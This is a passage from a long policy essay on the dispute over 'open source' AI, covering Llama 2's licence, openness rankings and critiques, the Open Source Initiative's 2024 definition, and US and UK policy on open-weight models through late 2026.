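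Another condition, which affected many more people, barred them from using Llama 2 or its answers to improve any other large language model, except one derived from Llama 2. Stanford researchers had made Alpaca by training one model on another's answers. A university could use this method with Llama 2 to improve a version of Llama, but not a competing open model such as EleutherAI's Pythia. Outside improvements would therefore tend to stay within Meta's family of models.

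Users also had to follow an acceptable-use policy. It banned crime, harassment, malware and spam, and whole fields of work, including military uses and the operation of critical infrastructure. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, and that person then had to delete the model. Open Future's *The Mirage of Open-Source AI* pointed out that people had to fill in a form and wait for an emailed link to get the model.

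The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed the wider access but asked Meta to correct its description of the model. Under the definition, a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or any field of work. The 700-million clause breaks the first rule and the acceptable-use policy breaks the second. The initiative opposes limits on fields of work because nobody knows in advance which uses will turn out to be valuable. Linux, for example, ended up in medical devices and rockets. Meta's ban on work with critical infrastructure could likewise stop people from doing something useful. Even a duty to obey the law causes trouble when laws conflict or are unjust.

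EleutherAI took a similar view. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*, it praised Meta's most permissive licence so far but called the "open source" label misinformation.

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had complained that Meta controlled LLaMA too little, while the Open Source Initiative objected to Meta setting any conditions at all. A licence that meets the Initiative's definition cannot forbid any use, even weapons research. The lack of such a ban matters less for safety than it seems to, because a criminal who has the weights can ignore Meta's policy, and those most likely to obey it are organisations with lawyers, such as hospitals and power companies.

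### Scoring openness piece by piece

Three researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands tried to measure openness without deciding who deserved the label. Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023), in *Opening up ChatGPT*, examined 15 alternatives to ChatGPT as they stood in June 2023. They rated each one as open, partly open or closed on 13 features:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Availability | Program code; training data of the base model; weights of the base model; human-feedback data; weights after human-feedback training |
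| Documentation | Licence; explanation of the code; architecture; preprint; peer-reviewed paper; data sheet |
| Access | Software package; API |

(In human-feedback training, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they preferred.)

All 15 projects were much more open than ChatGPT. The two most open were a system built on BigScience's BLOOMZ and LAION's Open Assistant, whose human-feedback data came from volunteers. At most half of the projects shared their human-feedback data, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. Many small projects could not identify their models' training data because they had fine-tuned another developer's model, and that developer had never documented the data.

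Some of this inherited data also came with legal problems. Falcon's developers advertised it for commercial use, but part of its training data came from Baize, a project that prohibited commercial use.

Llama 2 came out just too late for the study, but the team later added it to a larger ranking based on 14 features, now called the European Open Source AI Index. In July 2025 Llama 2 was 91st of the 99 text models listed, while BLOOMZ, a model of about the same age, was third. Long runs of models in reverse alphabetical order suggest many ties, so the exact positions mean little, but Llama 2 was clearly near the bottom. In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argued that the EU's special treatment of open-source systems had made this kind of assessment urgent.

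A total score can still mislead a particular user. A hospital that only wants to run a model privately may not care whether the developer wrote a paper, and a high score on everything else doesn't help an auditor who needs the training data.

### Why free weights might leave power where it was

In the most influential version of the criticism, *Open (For Business)* (2023), Widder, Whittaker and West argued that even a completely open model would not by itself produce a competitive market. Widder was at Carnegie Mellon University, Whittaker at the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, and West at the AI Now Institute. *Nature* published a revised version in 2024.

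"Open (For Business)" accepts that openness can let people inspect a system, reuse it and build on it. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo allowed all three, with a standard licence, public training data and detailed documentation. Llama 2 offered much less to inspect. But both gave users a finished model without the means to make the next one.

Computing power is the most obvious of these means. Only a few companies could afford to train the largest models, and most open projects rented or borrowed machines from one of them. Running a popular model is expensive too. Widder and colleagues cite a rough estimate that OpenAI used more computing power every week to run ChatGPT than it had used to train GPT-4. Most developers also relied on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, which works only with Nvidia's chips.

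Anyone can download Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, but turning such a collection into good training material takes a lot of work. BigScience combined 498 datasets for BLOOM, and people checked their quality by hand.

Developers also need people to label data and rate answers. For this work, OpenAI used an outsourcing company to hire workers in Kenya, who had to read disturbing material for low pay. Developers rarely publish anything about this labour, and critics rarely count this omission as a lack of openness.

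Finally, a developer has to reach customers, so a company that already has them can profit from free software more easily than the people who wrote it. In 2019 Amazon built its own version of MongoDB, a popular open database, and sold it through its cloud service. MongoDB's makers had already complained that cloud companies took all the value and gave nothing back.

### How outside work ends up in a company's products

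A large company can gain from giving technology away. Meta released PyTorch, a set of tools for building AI models, in 2017. By 2023 most academic AI papers used it, and three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta, as the fourth once had. Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch had been valuable because it made outside developers' work compatible with Meta's own systems. Widder and colleagues expected Llama to bring Meta the same benefit, as Luke Sernau's leaked memo had argued.

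Google had done something similar with Android, its phone operating system. Publishing the code attracted phone makers and app developers. The UK's competition authority later found that this had helped competition among apps but had not made it easier to launch a rival operating system. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for using Android to restrict competition. Widder and colleagues, who called fine-tuned AI products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", feared that AI would follow the same pattern. Many small companies would compete to adapt models, while a few large ones would decide what the models were like.

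Widder and colleagues also looked at who was using the word "open" in Brussels. LAION had written an open letter asking lawmakers to protect open-source AI, but the most active lobbying came from industry, including Google, Microsoft's GitHub and a trade group that represented IBM and Oracle. The researchers found it odd that these companies wanted to protect open-source AI when it was supposed to threaten them. They also thought Microsoft could gain either way, since GitHub was asking for exemptions while OpenAI was asking for licences that would apply only to models better than its own.

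The charge is fair as a warning about motives, but it doesn't describe everyone who lobbied. Three weeks earlier, GitHub, LAION, EleutherAI and others had accepted binding duties on documentation and risk assessment for open models. A company can also lobby for its own benefit and still be right that a rule is too burdensome for volunteers.

Widder and colleagues also responded to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's warning that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few similar models. They replied that this was already the case, and that a handful of popular open models would create the same problem. The second point is a good one, but it is not an argument for licensing, and they did not present it as one.

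The critics' case seems stronger on training models than on running them. Any cloud company with the right hardware can usually offer a model whose weights are public, so a customer who dislikes one host can move to another. The customer still has to pay somebody for computing, but no single company controls the model.

### What partial openness is good for

Some benefits of published weights don't depend on access to the training data. Liesenfeld and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew Codex, its programming model, with three days' notice. At least 100 research papers had used it, and nobody could repeat their experiments any more. With a copy of the weights, those researchers could have kept using the model, even if they knew nothing about how OpenAI had trained it. Hugging Face's staff likewise didn't need the training data when they used a Chinese model on their own machines to investigate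 the break-in of July 2026.

OpenUK said its board backed Llama 2 unanimously because the licence gave people legal certainty. Until then, many had been building on leaked weights. OpenUK had partnered with Meta on the launch, so it was not neutral, but it refused to call the model open source and used "open innovation" instead. This seems the most defensible position on Llama 2, because publishing the weights was useful but calling the model open source was wrong.

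Opponents of monopoly mostly treated openness as one tool among several. In December 2023 Tech Oversight (2023) and ten other groups wrote to the White House that Biden's order did too little about competition. They wanted support for open-source software, public computing, publicly owned alternatives and possibly rules to separate the different businesses of the largest companies. They pointed out that the five biggest technology companies had bought 73 AI startups by May 2023. Releasing weights for free does not prevent such purchases. Open Future's *AI and the Commons* (2024) agreed with Widder and colleagues that openness alone was not a complete solution, and called for investment in public digital infrastructure.

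Widder and colleagues had themselves called full openness necessary but not sufficient for a fair market. So the two sides disagreed less about whether companies should publish weights than about how much credit or regulatory relief they should get for doing so.

### The 2024 definition and the fight over data

The Open Source Initiative (2024) tried to settle the meaning of "open source AI" on 28 October 2024, when it published its Open Source AI Definition. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

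That last requirement stops short of publishing all the data. In the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the duty depends on what the developer can legally share:

| Training data | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Anyone may copy and share it | Publish it |
| Anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say exactly where to find it |
| People can obtain it, perhaps for a fee | Say exactly where to get it |
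| Nobody may share it, as with patient records | Describe in detail what it is and how the developer collected it |

The Open Source Initiative argued that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Under such a rule, a hospital could never publish an open-source model trained on its patients' records. Copyright law also differs between countries, so data that is legal to share in one may be illegal in another. The initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the example of Italy, where the state claims rights over images of Michelangelo's *David*. The initiative also thought that people who modify a trained model usually need its weights and training code more than the original data.

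Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed, while Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral, Microsoft's Phi-2 and xAI's Grok failed. BLOOM and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. Meta rejected the definition at once, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024).

Supporters of free software attacked the Open Source AI Definition as too permissive. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* (2024), Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy objected that the public could not reproduce a model without its training data. He said the Open Source Initiative had insisted on a definition that some existing system could meet, which gave too much weight to people who would profit from the label. The software definition had followed decades of practice,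 and he thought AI might need at least another ten years. He wanted the initiative to withdraw the text and reissue it as recommendations, but he admitted that he did not know whether fully public data was the only acceptable answer.

Ayah Bdeir, who led AI strategy at Mozilla, defended the compromise. She said an "ideologically pristine" standard that no developer would meet could backfire. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI also supported the definition, although her own group had published its data.

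Which side is right depends on what people want to do with the model. Someone who wants to adapt it can manage with the weights, the code and a good description of the data, but an auditor may need the data itself. A stricter standard would not have been impossible to meet, since the initiative itself reported in 2025 that OLMo's developers trained entirely on open datasets. Open Future took a middle view in *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024), which described the definition as most useful for clarifying what does not count as open source.

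The Open Source AI Definition has not ended the argument. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) counted only 25 organisations and 170 individuals among the definition's endorsers, with developers largely absent. A rival Open Weights Definition from 2025 guarantees only the freedom to use and share. In 2026, G7 ministers agreed that the meaning of both terms "remains disputed".

### How open the leading models are now

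The best Chinese developers have generally used less restrictive licences than Meta. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence with almost no conditions. Alibaba has used another standard licence for much of its Qwen family, and people have published more than 200,000 modified versions. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 under an altered MIT licence. By contrast, a commenter on the Open Source Initiative's forum noted that Meta's Llama 4 licence barred Europeans from using its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text.

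The Chinese companies share much less about how they make their models. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so R1 does not meet the 2024 definition, although its documentation was good enough for Hugging Face to start rebuilding it within days. In the December 2025 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers' disclosure out of 100, DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, OpenUK reports. IBM scored highest, at 95, and the average was 41, only slightly above the October 2023 average of 37.

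Rankings differ because they measure different things. IBM led Stanford's index, but its Granite model ranked below DeepSeek R1 and Qwen in the Radboud team's July 2025 list. A company can disclose a lot about its practices without releasing all the materials, or release a model freely and explain little.

The most open models are not the most capable. The Radboud team updated its scores in August 2026, and the table in a guide by Dingemanse (2024) then listed YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, first, followed by Apertus, from Switzerland, and BLOOMZ. Apertus has 70 billion parameters, while Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion. According to OpenUK, Llama, Mistral and Qwen were all well below the leaders in July. The Radboud team had called Mistral's largest model of December 2025 "lightweight on openness".

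Some critics did not accept even the most open models as open source. Stasenko (2026), in *The Commons we have not (yet) created*, argued that no AI, including OLMo, is open source in the way that software is. Amanda Brock, OpenUK's chief executive, made the related point that communities of programmers built most open-source software together, while companies build models themselves and then share the finished product.

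Users of open weights therefore depend on the company for the next version. Nobody can take back the weights of Llama 2 or Qwen 3.6, but Meta now keeps its best models closed, and Alibaba has offered its newer Qwen 3.7 only through its cloud service. These decisions are the best evidence so far for Widder and colleagues' argument. Kimi K3 is evidence against it, because it has come close to the best American models and its maker was not one of the companies they were worried about in 2023.

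### Critics who signed for openness

Several critics in this dispute signed Mozilla's 2023 joint statement alongside Meta's scientists. *Open (For Business)* has three authors, none of whom is among the 82 signatories whose names Mozilla displays. But Amba Kak of AI Now, Biderman and her EleutherAI colleague Aviya Skowron, who are all thanked in the paper for their comments, are on the list. Paul Keller of Open Future and Bdeir are too. Bruce Schneier also signed, although Widder and colleagues had quoted his claim of "LLM democratization" as an example of expecting too much from open models.

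These critics wanted more openness than Meta offered, but the statement set no minimum. Arvind Narayanan and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, signed the statement and later endorsed the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition, according to the initiative's *Endorser organizations*.

The agreement did not last once people had to define "open". Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, and Yann LeCun of Meta had both signed. After the definition came out, the initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* asked the public to press Zuckerberg and LeCun to change the Llama licence.

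## What changed in US and UK policy, and how much the campaign caused

Officials in Washington, Sacramento and London considered restricting powerful models, but by late 2026 neither the US nor the UK had a general licensing system for AI, and developers in both countries could still publish a model's weights. The campaign wanted this result, but so did many people who had no interest in open models, so the result alone is weak evidence that the campaign caused it. The evidence would be stronger if officials used the campaign's arguments or granted its detailed requests, and if elections, rivalry with China or ordinary corporate lobbying could not explain their decisions just as well.

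### The Commerce Department's review of open weights

In February 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the review Biden had ordered, asked the public for advice in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Some of its questions were awkward for open developers, including whether anyone could regain control of weights after publication and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that failed safety standards. NTIA also asked whether 10^26 operations would remain a useful threshold.

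But in the same notice, officials accepted part of the campaign's case before anyone had commented. They wrote that leaving foundation models to a few organisations could hold back innovation, and that open models could lessen the problem. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had run global policy at Mozilla, so he was probably already inclined to see benefits in openness.

On 25 March 2024, two days before the deadline, 23 organisations and 24 academics wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) organised the letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. Mozilla's 2023 statement had avoided specific policies, but this letter concerned a decision that Raimondo's department was about to make. The signatories cited the previous month's paper by Kapoor and colleagues, and wanted officials to judge open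 models by their marginal risk. They also wanted risk measured by more than computing power.

The signatories were especially worried about export controls on model weights, which a Commerce official had said his staff were discussing. Export controls can require a company to get a licence before sending something abroad. Since people abroad can download anything on a public website, a control that covered published weights would in effect have required a licence to publish them. The signatories expected small firms to suffer most.

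They also thought courts might strike down such a rule. In two earlier cases about encryption software, federal appeals judges found that the First Amendment protects source code, though one court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. It is uncertain whether this reasoning covers weights, which people can't read the way they read code.

The signatories asked for narrow remedies where openness made a risk worse, and did not claim that openness is always beneficial. Mozilla summarised this as a request to focus on applications more than on models, but its president, Mark Surman, had warned senators four months earlier against regulating only the final application.

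The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Fair Housing Alliance signed alongside the pro-market R Street Institute. No large AI company signed, although Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, signed as a McGill University professor.

In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring open weights rather than restricting them or simply accepting and promoting them. Officials had found too little evidence to justify restrictions then or to rule them out for good. They advised the government to collect evidence, decide which signs of danger would matter, and be ready to act.

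NTIA's advice is the clearest case of officials using the campaign's arguments in a decision. The agency organised its analysis around marginal risk and cited Kapoor and colleagues. Its advice was close to what the March signatories had requested, except that it kept restriction as an option, which they had not asked for. Still, officials might have reached the same conclusion without the letter. There was little evidence of serious harm from open language models at the time, and Lina Khan's Federal Trade Commission also supported open weights because they helped competition.

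The fight over export controls ended similarly. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. It exempted open-weight models because, it said, the benefits of allowing people to publish them currently outweighed the risks. The department thus gave the March signatories a very direct answer, though US export law had long treated published information leniently. The Trump administration dropped the whole rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

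### SB 1047 and Newsom's veto

California came much closer than Congress to passing a strict law. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

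Developers would not have needed permission to release a model, so this was not licensing. But the duties would have been hard to reconcile with publishing weights, because developers could not shut down other people's copies and might have been liable for what others did with them.

Wiener changed the bill to meet some of these objections. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer controlled. A developer would also stop being responsible for a version of its model once someone else had spent $10 million and used a large amount of computing to fine-tune it. The second change gave developers limited protection, because removing a model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against that.

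Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with an AI startup, also opposed it because she thought the shutdown duty would discourage people from building on open models. Zoe Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the US House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi opposed it too. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk supported the bill. Anthropic, which had obtained several amendments, thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

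Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for federal licensing in May 2023. Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed the state bill, which required no licence, arguing that such rules should be federal. This doesn't fit well with the theory that the largest companies wanted regulation in order to keep out competitors. OpenAI might have wanted a single national licence that it could help to design, but it evidently didn't want to be regulated by whichever government acted first.

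The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Critics of compute thresholds had been making the first argument for a year, and Ng and Howard had long made the second.

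Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message. But at a technology conference earlier that month, he said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on the open-source community. Politicians with the power to stop a bill rarely repeat one of the campaign's main arguments in public just before stopping it. Unlike the licensing plan in Congress, this bill had already passed the legislature, so it would almost certainly have become law if Newsom had signed it.

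His message also began by boasting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Pelosi had all made the same complaint to him, so he had plenty of reasons to act on it regardless of his views on volunteer developers. The open-source argument gave him a more appealing reason for the veto than protecting some of the state's richest companies. It may also have persuaded him, but his public statements can't show whether it influenced him more than the companies and Pelosi did.

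### Disclosure laws with the same threshold

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. He had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on model size, but this can't have been a decisive objection, because SB 53 also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The two bills differed mainly in the burden they put on developers.

Under SB 53, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It doesn't require annual audits or the ability to shut a model down, or bar developers from releasing models the state considers too dangerous. The same rules apply whether or not the developer publishes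 the weights.

New York followed a similar path. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that lawmakers bring it close to California's law, which meant dropping that ban. She kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and a duty to report incidents quickly.

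The influence of open-model supporters on SB 53 is fairly easy to trace. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li and two others. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the paper on marginal risk, was a lead writer of the group's report. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes all three. Critics of SB 1047 therefore helped design its replacement. But Wiener also needed a bill Newsom would sign, and disclosure was the obvious compromise regardless of who wrote the report.

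Campaigners held different views of these laws. Surman had accepted minimum standards for every developer, and the European open-source groups had asked for documentation and risk assessment. Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to override state rules. Congress may yet do so. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that the bipartisan federal draft of June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, and that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

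### Open models under Trump

Donald Trump's administration went further than Biden's and promoted open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told agencies to create a supportive environment for open models. It also recommended better access to computing for startups and academics, which Clément Delangue and Stella Biderman had asked Congress for in 2023.

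The plan gave familiar reasons for supporting open models, concerning startups, private data and academic research. It also argued that open models could become global standards, so America should make the leading ones. That argument had carried less weight in 2023, though Zuckerberg made it to senators that September. It gained much more force in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 in the week Trump took office.

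Other officials had adopted the argument about regulatory capture. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a huge incumbent requests safety regulation, officials should ask who would benefit. LeCun and Ng had been saying much the same since 2023.

These ideas reached the White House in large part because Trump won the 2024 election. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed him in July 2024, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at their firm, became a White House adviser on AI. Trump also disliked regulation in general. But Biden's Commerce Department had already declined to restrict open weights, so a Democratic victory would probably not have led to licensing. The election affected how enthusiastically the government supported open models more than whether it allowed them.

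### A review that is not a licence

By the spring of 2026 Trump's own officials were considering checks on frontier models. Tech Policy Press reported that some had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI", an idea Carpenter and Ezell had analysed two years earlier. Trump shelved a draft order on 21 May because he didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June.

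The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, lets developers volunteer models for testing. The National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If they do, the developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed 90 days and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The threshold is based on what a model can do, as Altman had preferred in 2023, not compute.

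The section of Trump's order on frontier models also says that it cannot be used to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing models. Three years after the May 2023 hearing, officials who wanted to test models felt they had to promise that they were not proposing licences. The order used the word "publication" to reassure people who wanted to publish models, whereas Biden's had used it when asking for recommendations on regulating some of them.

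That promise protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials can do under that section. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much machinery for government review it created. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). So the government can block access to a frontier model without a licensing system. But the suspension could work only because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled.

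In August officials finished the detailed framework for the reviews but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it would exempt open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specified that the exemption applied to open models made by US companies.

The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds, since a government has more reason to see a model early if it can't recall the model later. But American open models that summer were well behind the best closed ones, so officials may have thought they were giving up little. The exemption will matter more if an American company publishes the weights of a frontier model.

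Open developers had little part in the discussions. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House showed the framework to a selected group of companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source ones. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy helped the biggest laboratories. CDT, which had organised the March 2024 letter with Mozilla, was one of the two organisations that led this request. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so most open developers could not read the rules from which they had apparently won an exemption.

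In August David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, repeated the old accusation about licensing. He said Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026), referring to the state offices that issue driving licences.

### The 2026 debate over Chinese open models

In July 2026 the dispute turned to Chinese models. The Chinese company Moonshot had just introduced Kimi K3, and US officials accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The administration was also reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

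Two letters followed within days. An association of small technology companies organised the first with 179 startups on 22 July. According to *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, nearly half of the startups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open models, and they warned that a full ban would put many of them out of business.

Jensen Huang promoted the second letter, of 24 July. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists the letter's 25 original signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mozilla, Mistral, Replit and Andreessen Horowitz, which had all taken part in the disputes of 2023. But none of the 25 was a university or a civil-rights group. According to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Google,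 Amazon, OpenAI and EleutherAI.

The signatories repeated most of the campaign's arguments about competition, control over data and outside inspection. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are very hard to trace or reverse. They opposed early restrictions and asked for shared datasets and testing tools, and for computing power for startups and researchers. They also wanted lawmakers to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying. The letter doesn't mention China, although everyone involved knew that Chinese models had prompted it. An appeal for American leadership was easier for American companies to sign than a defence of their access to Kimi K3.

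Many signatories had money at stake. Forlini points out that more open models mean more customers for Nvidia's chips, and that Replit benefits from cheap models because it builds on those of other companies. OpenAI may have disliked the precedent of officials deciding which models companies can offer. Its president, Greg Brockman, defended access to models. He gave $26 million to Trump's political group in January 2026, so the company had little need for a letter to get the administration's attention.

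Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a post published by the company, Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, on grounds similar to Kapoor and Narayanan's. He wrote that a ban would do little about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But he disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. He accepted that the compulsory tests he wanted would need Beijing's agreement to be effective.

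No general ban had followed by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Congress was considering narrower measures. A House bill would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department and also cover "derivative models", including those made by fine-tuning or distilling a listed Chinese model. An American startup that had built on Kimi K3 could therefore lose government customers even if it hosted the model itself.

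In November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation. Their chairmen compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. They thought models would be harder to remove, because companies can rename them and build them into other products. The committees questioned companies, including DoorDash, about their use of Chinese models. DoorDash had signed the July letter.

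The committees' findings partly support the campaign. They found that American companies use Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open alternative. Their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". Others cover tracking where Chinese models run and punishing illicit distillation.

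The chairmen also reported that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as an American model that its developer had, five months earlier, considered too dangerous for general release. In 2024, NTIA had advised the government to act if the evidence of danger grew. That evidence has grown, but the most dangerous open models now come from companies over which US law has little power.

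The administration chose to restrict chips instead. On 15 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading export restrictions by remotely using advanced chips in other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that American AI companies were also limiting Chinese developers' access to their models' answers. These measures may slow the development of new Kimi models, but they do not make it illegal to download the most recent one.

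The July letters may have helped to prevent a ban, but diplomacy is at least as good an explanation. In June, before either letter, the administration held off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. That day, Hedlin complained that what to do about open models had received surprisingly little attention (2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

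### Why Britain has no licensing system

Britain had chosen to regulate AI lightly before the campaign began. In March 2023, two months before Altman asked for licences, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new one. In late October, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Mozilla's joint statement came out after that speech, so it can't have caused the decision.

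At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they agreed that developers of the most capable models had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, but they took no position on open weights and proposed no licences. Several companies, including Meta and Mistral, supported a plan for voluntary government testing of new frontier models before release.

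The House of Lords was more receptive to the campaign's argument about regulatory capture. In February 2024 its Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models and warned that officials who relied on industry experts could end up serving the largest firms. It called for safeguards such as outside challenge to officials' advice and clear rules on conflicts of interest. The committee also thought the government had focused too narrowly on extreme risks, and asked it not to burden low-risk open models. But it recommended work on mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models.

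The committee had reinforced a policy that Sunak already held, and the government kept to it in its reply that spring. Ministers accepted that the most capable models would probably need binding rules one day, but wanted to understand the risks first.

Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and won the July 2024 election. The King's Speech that month mentioned legislation, but ministers repeatedly delayed a bill, reportedly in part to avoid diverging from the Trump administration. The UK appears to have no binding law on frontier models in force in late 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation and cannot block a release.

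### Separating the campaign from other causes

| Decision | What the campaign wanted | What happened | Did officials use its arguments? | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce review, 2024 | No restriction on publishing weights | Monitoring, with restriction kept as an option | Yes, especially marginal risk | Little evidence of harm; sympathetic officials |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A veto, or protection for open models | Amendments, then a veto | Yes, in Newsom's public remarks | Large companies and senior Democrats |
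| California and New York laws, 2025 | Members disagreed | Disclosure above 10^26 operations, without licences | In California, through Newsom's experts | Lawmakers needed the governors' signatures |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Support for open models | Support, with release left to developers | Yes | Trump's election; DeepSeek |
| Trump's order and review, 2026 | No licensing | Voluntary review; US open models reportedly exempt | The order rules out licences but doesn't credit the campaign | Fear of losing the lead to China |
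| Chinese open models, 2026 | No ban | No general ban by mid-October; narrower bans proposed | Not clearly | Diplomacy; cost to US businesses |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Duties suited to open developers | Lighter duties for open models without systemic risk | Possibly, on practical details | France, Germany and Italy |
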